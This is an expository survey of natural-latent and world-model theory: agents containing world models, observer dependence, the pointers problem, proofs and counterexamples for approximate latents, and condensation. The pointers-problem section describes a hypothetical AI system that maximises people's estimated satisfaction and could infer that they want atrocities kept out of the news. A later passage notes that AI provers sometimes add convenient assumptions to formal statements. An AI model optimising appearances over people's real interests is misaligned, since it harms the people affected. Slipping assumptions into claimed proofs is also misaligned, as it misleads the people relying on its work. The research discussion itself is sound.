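In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an outsider could learn about an environment just from the choices of an agent that succeeds in it. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

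The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to estimate this probability. She asks the robot either to raise its left arm and then open the door on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or to raise its right arm and then open the door on more than k. An optimal robot will choose whichever outcome is more likely. It raises its right arm for every k up to 29 and its left arm from 30 onwards, so the experimenter can estimate the probability as 30/100.

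Imperfect agents switch at slightly the wrong point. If the true probability of a transition is P, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens once in a thousand times, it is 0.005, almost five times the transition's probability. An agent can therefore be quite successful without knowing much about rare events.

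Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even its optimal choices need not imply any limit on any single transition probability. In their theorem, long-term goals make a model necessary because they force the agent to compare long chains of possible events.

They also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered probabilities. The probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, and the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and the experimenters could query the agents as often as they liked.

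The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. He also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

His result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so an optimal agent can move at random until it has passed through the right states often enough. It needs to know the transition probabilities only for its first move, when it chooses between the two bets, and it may never find out whether it won. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying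 world.

These theorems support the idea that broad competence requires knowledge of the environment, whatever the agent's goals. They provide less support for shared abstractions, because the experimenter supplies the list of states. If the states of a gas were detailed arrangements of its molecules, the agent would have to be able to steer the gas into any of them. If the states were temperatures, the method would recover a model of temperatures. The theorems don't explain why an agent would describe the gas one way rather than the other. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that a model is implicit in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

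### How much the observer contributes

Dana has no use for the temperature because of what she cares about. Martín Soto raised a similar case in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), his published conversation with Wentworth. He suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only for agents that care about large-scale patterns, and that someone interested in the exact position of one particle would not need it.

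Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume summarise all the information an earlier state of the gas contains about a later one. The particle's position is part of the later state, so these variables are still a complete summary for an agent that wants to predict that position. If the agent cares about something unpredictable, such as a late digit of the position, it needs no abstraction. Soto replied that one could group the possible states of the gas by the particle's position, and that this grouping might be unrelated to pressure.

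The expected-utility derivation supports part of Wentworth's position, that no preference makes the distant evidence more informative than the summary, and part of Soto's, that an agent can have preferences for which the summary is useless.

Wentworth next answered that agents' observations determine which features of the world they can distinguish, and that agents can only choose how much of that information to throw away. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions must then depend on an agent's senses and possibly also on its goals.

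Argon, for example, has several isotopes, which are chemically almost identical but differ in mass. An observer who can tell them apart needs an extra variable for their proportions in a box of argon, because collisions don't change those proportions. An observer who can't tell them apart will still predict the pressure accurately without this variable.

Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hoped to look inside an AI system and find concepts that people recognise. The system might have developed a goal about molecular details and built its abstractions around that goal. Wentworth answered that dangerous and useful systems will have general intelligence. In some games, players learn the winning conditions late but can gather resources and information in the meantime. An agent with this kind of goal benefits from learning many abstractions in advance and from picking up new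 ones when it needs them. Wentworth claimed that people can do this too, so a person could probably understand the system's molecular concepts after paying attention to them.

Soto added that agents can extend their senses. For example, people built thermal cameras to detect infrared light, which human eyes can't see. As agents acquire more instruments and more general methods, the differences they started with might gradually disappear. He found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for how much those differences would shrink.

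A system may also be able to learn a concept without using it. If it could understand the human concept of a tree but did all its planning with something else, someone looking inside it might find no representation of trees. The theorem about memory is stronger here because it identifies what an agent must store, but it applies only if the agent might face a sufficiently varied set of games. Learning an unfamiliar concept can also be hard, even for people with the same kind of brain, as anthropologists found when they studied traditional navigation in the Pacific.

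In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth put more emphasis on the world itself. He argued that the same few quantities summarise everything that any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, can use to predict a gas's motion after a fairly short time. This is consistent with what he conceded to Soto if every physical observer has limited precision. Collisions magnify errors so quickly that measuring ordinary air to a hundred extra decimal places would extend the forecast by only about a hundred-millionth of a second. Differences between observers therefore hardly matter for a gas, but they matter much more for the solar system, where errors grow so slowly that a tenfold improvement in precision can extend predictions by millions of years.

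The philosophy of physics gives further reasons for caution. To define the entropy of a classical gas, a physicist counts the detailed states that are compatible with its large-scale properties. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so the physicist must first divide them into cells, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell. Changing the cell size is fairly harmless, because for a fixed number of molecules it adds the same constant to every entropy and doesn't affect the temperature. The choice of large-scale properties matters more, as the isotope example shows.

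Different scales also call for different variables, and it can be hard to connect the variables used at one scale to those used at another. For example, sunlight forms bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these curves, and a wave theory needs special approximations to recover the pattern. The mathematics of natural latents can allow for such differences because it defines latents relative to a choice of observables. Agents working at very different scales might therefore share few variables, even if each has found natural ones.

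Soto considered defining a natural abstraction as a summary that is good on average over many observers and goals. He noted that this would help only if the observers' abstractions were already similar, so researchers would still need to find out how much they converge.

### The pointers problem

Alice and Bob have preferences about the speeds of molecules, which appear in both of their models. Human values are rarely about variables so easily shared between models. People cared about trees and about each other long before anyone knew about molecules. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latents in people's own models of the world.

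A person may never observe these latents. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out. They want the friend to be happy, and merely believing it would not fulfil that wish. If Λ stands for the latents in a person's model, the person's utility is u(Λ), but they can only calculate an estimate, E[u(Λ) | observations].

A machine that tried to maximise the estimate could do terrible things. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person usually doesn't notice and ranks a world low only when mass graves appear in the news, so the system could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

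The system should instead aim for a high value of u(Λ) itself, but Λ is defined only within the person's model. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latents, and what it means for them to correspond. A system that adopts the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

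Asking people to rank the system's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, because they would have to predict the consequences using their own models. The model of someone who lived before modern science, for example, would not have included genetic engineering. Watching how people behave is not enough either, because a person can value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, and nothing they do would reveal this.

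Natural latents offer a partial solution. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a radically different model could notice the pattern people call trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others. If a person's concept is a natural latent over some observables, and the person and the machine agree on the probabilities of those observables, the translation theorem guarantees that the concept is a function of any latent the machine uses to mediate between the observables. The machine could then have the person's variable without adopting the rest of the person's model. It would still need to learn what the person wants for trees, but the wish would refer to something definite.

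Many things people value are harder to translate. A happy smile and a forced one can look identical in a photograph, so a person's happiness is not redundant over photographs. It might be redundant over richer observables, such as long records of the person's behavior, speech and brain responses, but this would require showing that each record is enough by itself to determine their happiness.

Some latents in a person's model have no counterpart in a better one. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. On learning that ghosts don't exist, that person might stop caring, or might decide that they had really valued respect for the dead. Translating between the models can't determine which of these a machine should act on, because the better model contains no ghosts.

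## Approximate latents: counterexamples and proofs (2024 to 2026)

The translation theorem guarantees that a machine has a person's concept, but only if the two assign the same probabilities to the observables and the concept is a natural latent. In practice both conditions hold only approximately. Two learners never have exactly the same probabilities, and a little noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent, as it does for a bit and its noisy copy.

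Small errors in mediation and redundancy add uncertainty to a translation, but at most a small multiple of the errors. This bound assumes that the two agents have the same distribution over the observables. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that if the KL divergence between two agents' distributions is small, the agents' natural latents contain nearly the same information. In June 2024 they published a counterexample, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

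### A million-bit channel

A channel takes a message X₁ of a million random bits and delivers an output X₂. If the channel works, X₂ equals X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

Bob assigns about 2⁵⁰ times less probability than Alice does to the outcomes she expects, and vice versa. The KL divergence between their distributions is therefore about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million-bit message, but their natural latents have almost nothing in common.

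| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latent | The message | A constant |
| Mediation error | 0 | 10⁻⁹ bits |
| Redundancy error | 10⁻⁹ bits | 0 |
| Information about the observables | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

Alice's latent has a redundancy error because there is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output reveals none of the message's million bits. Bob's latent has a mediation error because there is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the message and the output share a million bits that a constant doesn't explain. Each error is about a billionth of a bit.

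More generally, for a message of n bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about n/2ᵐ bits, the divergence is about m bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If m is 100 and n is 2⁵⁰, the errors are about 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, while the latents differ by 2⁵⁰ bits. So no bound of the kind Wentworth and Lorell wanted can exist.

The translation theorem fails here because Bob's constant mediates only under his own probabilities. Under Alice's, it leaves a million bits of shared information unexplained, and she can't work out the message from a constant.

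### Do Alice and Bob nearly agree?

These two agents' predictions are hardly similar. One would give odds of 10¹⁵ to one that the output will match the message, and the other would give the same odds that it won't. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the distributions are intuitively very different, and that KL divergence might be the wrong way to compare them. They were reluctant to give it up because it fits well with information theory and thermodynamics, which they hoped to connect to their theory later.

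Alice and Bob could also easily resolve the disagreement by comparing the first 100 bits of the message and the output. They would both become almost certain of the same answer and would then agree about the remaining 999,900 bits.

One reader questioned whether natural latents should survive such a change. The evidence in a short paper can be enough to choose between two theories of how the brain works, and researchers who read it may start describing the brain with completely different variables. The number of bits needed to change someone's mind has little to do with the size of the system. Another reader expected sudden changes of this kind, similar to phase changes in physics, but hoped they would be rare.

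Wentworth and Lorell also suggested requiring agents to use a more robust natural latent. Each agent could redraw the message from the output and the output from the message, then use the pair of new values as the latent. Alice expects the pair to be two copies of the message, while Bob expects two unrelated strings. But if both see the same pair, their conclusions about the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average.

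In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for this construction. The KL divergence between the two agents' joint distributions over the observables and their redrawn values is the divergence over the observables plus one term for each redraw, and none of those terms can exceed the divergence over the observables. With n observables, the agents' conclusions therefore differ by at most n + 1 times the original divergence, or 150 bits in this case. Wentworth and Lorell considered the bound mediocre because it grows with n, but this growth matters little when there are only two or three observables.

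A simpler variable, which equals the message if it arrived intact and is blank otherwise, also works for both agents in this example. Its errors are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits under either agent's probabilities. Alice expects it to contain the message, and Bob expects it to be blank. Someone who thought the channel equally likely to be working or broken would find a redundancy error of 1 bit, compared with about 500,000 bits for the message itself. A commenter suggested that realistic agents would do something similar by keeping separate latents for each hypothesis and assigning a probability to each.

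Even if a robust latent exists, though, the agents may not both use it. Bob has little reason to maintain a variable he expects to always be blank.

### Latents that contain noise

Approximation causes a different problem within a single agent's model, because there are two ways to define redundancy. For two observables, the errors are as follows:

| | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
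|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) |
| Redundancy, knowing X₁ | I(Λ; X₂ \| X₁) | H(Λ \| X₁) |
| Redundancy, knowing X₂ | I(Λ; X₁ \| X₂) | H(Λ \| X₂) |

The stochastic definition measures how much more one could learn about the latent from the second observable after seeing the first, while the deterministic definition measures how much uncertainty about the latent remains after seeing the first. The information gained can't exceed the remaining uncertainty, so a deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one with errors at least as small.

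The converse is false. A commenter gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goosebumps. Suppose both happen at nearly the same temperatures. Once you know the temperature, seeing the mirror gives you almost no more information about the goosebumps. Once you have seen the mirror, observing the goosebumps gives you almost no more information about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but it isn't a deterministic one, because you can't determine the exact temperature from the mirror.

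The obvious replacement in this case is whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog up. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever two observables have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, they also have a deterministic one that can replace it, with errors only a few times larger. The conjecture is true when the errors are zero, because the block label from the table of possible combinations is a deterministic natural latent.

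If the conjecture held in general, the theory could use deterministic latents, which have simpler proofs and stronger guarantees, without excluding anything important. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They hoped the errors would grow by at most a factor of two or three, and wanted a bound that held for errors of any size.

Rounding a stochastic latent reduces one error but increases the other, as with the bias of Carol's coin. A proof must show that some compromise always keeps all the errors small.

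### The proof of August 2025

After four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". It had three main steps:

1. Discard the latent's value and draw a new one from its distribution given X₂ alone. The new latent has no connection with X₁ except through X₂, so one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero.
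2. Among the latents that are at least as good as the new one, choose one that is impossible to improve in one respect without making it worse in another.
3. If two values of this latent can both occur with the same value of X₂, calculus shows that they imply the same probabilities for X₁. Merging them therefore loses nothing. After every such merger, X₂ determines the latent.

In the mirror example, the first step would be to guess a temperature from whether the mirror had fogged up, and the last would be to merge temperatures until only two values remained. The second step doesn't provide a way to find the best latent, so the proof showed only that a deterministic latent exists.

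The first step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), according to which the redraw could multiply the redundancy error by at most 9. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell had first shrunk all the errors in the same proportion by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. When two distributions are very close, KL divergence behaves like the square of an ordinary distance, so they could finish the proof with geometry.

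In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the lemma was false while trying to improve the proof's bound. Using a blank makes probabilities smaller but doesn't bring them closer together in the sense the proof requires, so the geometric approximation never becomes accurate. For example, if two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing both by 1,000 gives 0.0009 and 0.0001, which still differ by a factor of nine.

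At first Gillen and Harwood didn't believe their counterexample, and one of them spent a day looking for a numerical error in his code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and dismissed them as numerical errors. Gillen and Harwood then recalculated their counterexample with higher precision, and with Lorell's help they found cases in which the redraw multiplies the error without limit.

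### Why redrawing fails

A machine with a one in a trillion chance of a fault on any given day illustrates the problem. Its warning light comes on with probability one half during a fault and never otherwise. X₁ is whether the light is on, X₂ is whether there is a fault, and the latent is equal to X₁.

This latent is a copy of X₁, so it is a perfect mediator. Its only error is the uncertainty about the light that remains once we know whether there is a fault. That uncertainty is 1 bit during a fault and zero otherwise, so the error averages 10⁻¹² bits.

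Now redraw the latent from X₂. When there is a fault, the new latent reports "on" or "off" at random, regardless of what the light does. In a quarter of faults the light is off but the latent reports "on". For someone who can see only the light, this report reveals a fault that they would have thought extremely unlikely, which gives them about 41 bits of information. The redundancy error is now about 10.3 × 10⁻¹² bits, more than ten times the original. The rarer the fault, the larger the ratio becomes. (The lemma assumed that every combination was possible, but giving the impossible ones minute probabilities would hardly change these figures.)

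Within days, Lorell used a language model to help prove a related result that does hold for KL divergence. If one redraws the latent from one observable and then from the other, the final distribution's divergence from the original is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. But this divergence is averaged over the original distribution, in which the latent is never "on" while the light is off, so it gives no weight to the case that causes the problem.

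Wentworth and Lorell initially thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. But the machine is not a counterexample to the conjecture itself, because the light is already a deterministic natural latent with an error of 10⁻¹² bits.

The failed proof did not affect the translation theorem in the 2025 paper either, because the theorem assumes that the latent is deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten the paper around deterministic latents partly because they believed they had proved the conjecture. The minimality, maximality and uniqueness results in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which they had published a year before the failed proof, also assume a deterministic latent. But once the proof failed, they could no longer be sure that these results covered every case of interest.

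Wentworth and Lorell also lost a practical method, at least temporarily. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. They had planned to find such triples and then calculate the deterministic latent behind each one, but they no longer knew that this latent always existed.

### Changing the measure of error

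Two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell repaired the first step by using another measure of error. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), he compares distributions U and V through their average, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U, V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Unlike KL divergence, this quantity is never more than 1 bit, so an event with a tiny probability can't make it huge. Its square root also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

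Suppose the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and a mediation error ε_med, all measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Redrawing the latent from X₁ makes the first redundancy error zero. Lorell proves that the other redundancy error is then at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². His proof follows a path between distributions in which each step is no longer than one of the original errors. Both bounds are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

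In the example of the machine, the Jensen–Shannon redundancy error actually falls slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 trillionths of a bit.

The result covers only the redrawing step. The argument for merging values used KL divergence, so the conjecture remained unproved. Lorell was also unsure whether the change of measure was justified. One commenter argued that KL divergence suits the theory because it measures the loss in predictive accuracy from using the wrong distribution for the world, and minds should prefer models that keep this loss low. Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such direct connection with this loss.

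### How much does determinism cost?

Gillen and Harwood went on trying to prove the conjecture for KL divergence. They reported their progress in January 2026 in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Any pair of observables has at least three deterministic latents, each with only one error that isn't zero:

- A constant has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂).
- A copy of X₁ has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂).
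- A copy of X₂ has a redundancy error of H(X₂ | X₁).

The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most min[I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁)]. Harwood first described this bound the previous autumn.

For a fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.1, these three errors are 0.531, 0.469 and 0.469 bits. Copying either variable is slightly better than using a constant, and no other deterministic latent does better. A latent that includes some noise can have a smaller total stochastic error:

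| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, knowing X₁ | Redundancy error, knowing X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 bits |
| A hidden bit that X₁ and X₂ both copy | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.342 bits |
| A noisy summary of both | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 bits |

The noisy summary has the form that Gillen and Harwood found to be best by computer search. If X₁ and X₂ agree, the latent matches them about 96% of the time. If they disagree, it is equally likely to match either one. By the deterministic measure this would be a poor latent, with a total error of about 0.9 bits. The best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.469 bits, about 1.75 times the 0.269 bits of the best stochastic one.

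The ratio is largest when the noisy copy is wrong about 11% of the time. A constant latent and a latent that copies one observable then both have an error of half a bit, while the best noisy latent has an error of about 0.275 bits, a ratio of 1.82. Gillen and Harwood found no larger ratio for any pair of two-valued observables. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios they found were around 1.79, although their search often got stuck on latents that weren't the best. They had almost proved that their noisy latent is the best one for a fair bit and its noisy copy. They had shown that no small change improves it, but had not ruled out a very different latent with a smaller error.

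Given the three simple latents, the conjecture would follow in general if no stochastic latent had an error below some fixed fraction of Harwood's bound. But a commenter pointed out that no such fraction exists. Suppose two bit strings have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, with each half k bits long. All three terms in the bound equal k bits, yet the shared half is a natural latent with zero error. A proof would therefore have to consider deterministic latents more complicated than constants and copies.

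Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was probably true, because it held when the errors were zero, seemed to hold for Jensen–Shannon divergence, and dozens of hours of automated searching had found no counterexample. They had no good ideas for proving it, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might do so within the next year or two.

### A proof checked by a computer

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof that he had produced in about a month with the help of several language models. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, the theorem guarantees a deterministic function of them, Γ, such that

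I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the observables. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

He didn't explain the argument in prose, because he considered it too ugly to present, and he didn't explain where 1771 came from. The proof shows that the conjecture is true but gives little idea of why, and it provides no practical way to construct Γ.

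Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but the statement could still differ from what its author meant. Readers worried about this because AI systems sometimes add convenient assumptions. One researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to that version with a small amount of code, then ran the result through a checker that is less likely than the standard one to accept an invalid proof. It passed, which is good evidence that Lorell proved the intended statement.

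The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. A commenter wanted a theorem that kept the mediation error fixed and limited the redundancy error separately, but a language model found a counterexample using the noisy copy. In it, the latent reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly less than the 0.531 bits of a constant, and its redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent with a mediation error that low can't be constant, and every non-constant deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times as large. If the latent reveals X₁ even less often, the ratio grows without limit.

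One contributor soon extended the result to any number of observables, using a language model to produce a Lean proof. The proof covers both strong and weak redundancy, and its constant depends on the number of observables. For two observables, contributors reduced C from 1771 to 698 and then to 96. Another result showed that C must be at least about 1.948, so the worst cases found in the earlier searches were not quite the worst possible.

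The size of the constant C matters a great deal for the standard examples. In a litre of air, each half supplies about half a bit of information about the temperature that the other half lacks, so the temperature's stochastic errors add up to about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. The two halves share only about 35 bits of information about the temperature, so even a latent that never varies would do better. With C = 2, the total error would be at most about 2 bits out of 35. Lorell expects the true constant to be between 2 and 5, and made reducing the theorem's constant his first priority.

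## Condensation: many latents at once (2025 to 2026)

Noise can rule out a natural latent, and there is also no natural latent when a few observables share something that the rest lack, as with the three boxes of doughnuts. Wentworth's forest has the same structure, because two oaks resemble each other in ways that neither resembles a pine.

Let A, B, C₁, C₂ and C₃ be independent fair bits, and let the observables be

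X₁ = (A, B, C₁), X₂ = (A, B, C₂), X₃ = (A, C₃).

The first two observables are oaks and the third is a pine. A is a fact about trees in general, B is a fact about oaks, and each C is specific to one tree. A and B can both be recovered from either oak, so any mediator must determine both bits. B can't be recovered from the pine, so no mediator can be recovered from every tree. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is both minimal among mediators and maximal among redundant variables. Here the minimal mediator is (A, B), while the maximal redundant variable is A alone.

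The pair (A, B) is still a minimal latent, because the trees are independent given both bits and any two trees reveal them. But it puts a fact about oaks into the concept that is supposed to cover all trees, the flaw Wentworth noticed in his own definition in 2022. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) avoids this by using many latents at once, each with a list of the observables it helps to explain. A's list can then include all three trees, and B's only the oaks.

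### A latent for every group

Three observables form seven non-empty groups, and Eisenstat's theory allows one latent, Y_S, for each group S. Most of these latents can be constants. The only rule is that the latents whose groups include an observable must together determine it. For the trees, one choice is Y₁₂₃ = A, Y₁₂ = B, Y₁ = C₁, Y₂ = C₂ and Y₃ = C₃, with constants for the other two groups.

Many worse choices also obey the rule, so the theory needs a score. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, explains the score with an imaginary information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions (the observables) from a known list. The answers are in notebooks (the latents), each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The score depends only on how much text the clerk fetches, and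 less is better.

Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. It is better for the manager to explain these equations in a separate notebook, tagged only with the subjects that need it, than to repeat the explanation in both subjects' notebooks. Repeating it would make no difference to a visitor who asked about only one subject, but a visitor who asked about both would get the explanation twice.

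The notebook on fluid mechanics can also be shorter, because the clerk always fetches the one on differential equations along with it. Eisenstat's conditioned score therefore charges each latent only for what it adds to the latents above it, meaning those that belong to larger groups containing its own group:

score(G) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T ⊋ S), summed over every group S that overlaps G.

(He also defines a simple score, which adds up the full entropy of every latent, as though each had to be decoded without the others.) Since the latents being scored determine the observables in G, the score can't be lower than the joint entropy of those observables, H(X_G).

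The table lists the scores, in bits, for four ways to describe the trees. The first gives each tree its own latent, a complete copy of that tree. The second gives all three trees a single latent that contains all five bits. The third gives the minimal latent (A, B) to all three trees and each quirk to its own tree. The fourth separates A from B.

| Question about | Lowest possible | Three copies | One record | (A, B) together | A and B separate |
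|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First oak | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second oak | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pine | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both oaks | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| First oak and pine | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second oak and pine | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The minimal latent does badly only on a question about the pine alone, because the clerk also has to fetch an irrelevant fact about oaks. Separating A from B reaches the lower bound for every group. Eisenstat calls a set of latents that does this a perfect condensation.

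Compression, as studied in Claude Shannon's information theory, aims only to make the description of everything as short as possible. Only the bottom row measures this, and three of the four descriptions tie there at 5 bits. Demski points out that a well-compressed file is usually an unintelligible mess that one has to unpack before using any of it. Even the shortest program that prints some data may be such a mess, though people often imagine it as something like an elegant scientific theory of that data. In his account, condensation forces a description to have meaningful parts by rewarding it for answering small questions using few bits.

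### What a perfect score requires

The excess of a score over its lower bound splits into two parts. If L_G stands for all the latents that contribute to at least one observable in G, then

score(G) − H(X_G) = D(P‖Q) + H(L_G | X_G).

Here P is the true distribution of those latents, and Q is the distribution they would have if each one depended only on the latents above it. The first part measures any further dependence between latents, and the second measures how much information in the latents is missing from the observables in G. Neither part can be negative, so the score is perfect exactly when both are zero.

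For every group to have a perfect score, two conditions must therefore hold, and Eisenstat proves that they are also sufficient:

- Each observable determines every latent that contributes to it, so H(Y_S | X_i) = 0 whenever i is in S.
- The latents form a Bayes net with arrows from larger groups to the smaller groups inside them. In symbols, the joint distribution of the latents is the product of P(Y_S | all Y_T with T ⊋ S) over every S.

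These conditions serve the same purpose as redundancy and mediation, but they apply to one group at a time. Either oak alone reveals B, and the first condition requires nothing more because B doesn't contribute to the pine.

### Why two perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables, with latents Y and Z. Let Y⊇S stand for Alice's latent for the group S together with all her latents above it, and define Z⊇S in the same way for Bob. Eisenstat's agreement theorem is that each of these determines the other:

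H(Y⊇S | Z⊇S) = H(Z⊇S | Y⊇S) = 0 for every group S.

The proof can use the result that a mediator determines whatever is redundant, over and over:

1. Every observable in S determines Y⊇S, by the first condition. Bob's latents for that observable determine the observable, so they determine Y⊇S too.
2. Take two observables in S. By the second condition, Bob's latents for one are independent of his latents for the other, given the latents that contribute to both. Those common latents are therefore a mediator, and they determine Y⊇S because it is available on both sides.
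3. Bring in the other members of S one at a time. In the end, only the latents that contribute to every member of S are left, and these are Z⊇S.

The theorem matches stacks of latents, not individual ones. Alice might use B as her latent for oaks, while Bob uses a bit that records whether A and B are equal. Bob's score is also perfect, because either oak reveals his bit and the bit adds 1 bit of information to A. Bob's bit alone reveals nothing about B, but anyone who also knows A can convert Bob's bit into B and back. The latent for the full set of observables has nothing above it, so it must be the same for both agents up to relabelling.

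According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory implies a universally correct way to represent the world, and would rather explain how agents can share concepts without one. Demski notes that the mathematics of Eisenstat's result doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

It is correct only relative to the observables. Eisenstat calls them "given variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme, and Demski suggests thinking of them as questions one wants to answer. Alice and Bob must start with the same questions, so condensation, like natural latents, doesn't solve the problem of choosing observables.

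### When one observation is not enough

A single observable rarely determines all the latents above it. One flip of Carol's coin is little evidence of its bias. Suppose the latent records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. To answer a question about one flip, a clerk must then fetch 3.3 bits about the coin and 0.7 bits for the flip itself, or 4 bits in total, compared with 1 bit for the flip alone.

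The proof of agreement still works if groups of observables take the place of single ones. Choose any groups G₁, …, Gₖ, and let L₁, …, Lₖ be Bob's latents for each group. If ∩ picks out the latents that several of these sets have in common, then for any latents Y in Alice's model,

H(Y | L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₖ) ≤ Σⱼ H(Y | X_Gⱼ) + Σⱼ I(L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lⱼ₋₁; Lⱼ | L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lⱼ),

where the second sum starts at j = 2. The first sum is what Alice's latents contain that the groups don't reveal. The second measures how far Bob's latents depart from the hierarchy that a perfect condensation would have.

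Eisenstat's general result, the objectivity theorem, is a bound of this kind, and its usefulness depends on the choice of groups. Larger groups reveal Alice's latents more reliably, which makes the first sum smaller. But more of Bob's latents contribute to a larger group, so the set on the left grows, and recovering one of Alice's concepts may require several of Bob's.

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a case where a good choice is available. Someone draws several dice from a bag of biased dice, rolls them in pairs many times, and records only the total of each roll. Ten dice, with 1,000 rolls of every pair, produce 45,000 totals. Each die contributes to 9,000 of them, and any two dice share only 1,000. One total reveals very little about either die, but thousands of totals from different pairs can reveal a die's bias quite precisely.

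He calls a set of latents like this an almost perfect condensation. It must meet three conditions:

- The number of latents is limited.
- Any sufficiently large sample of the observables to which a latent contributes nearly determines the latent.
- The latents nearly form the required hierarchy.

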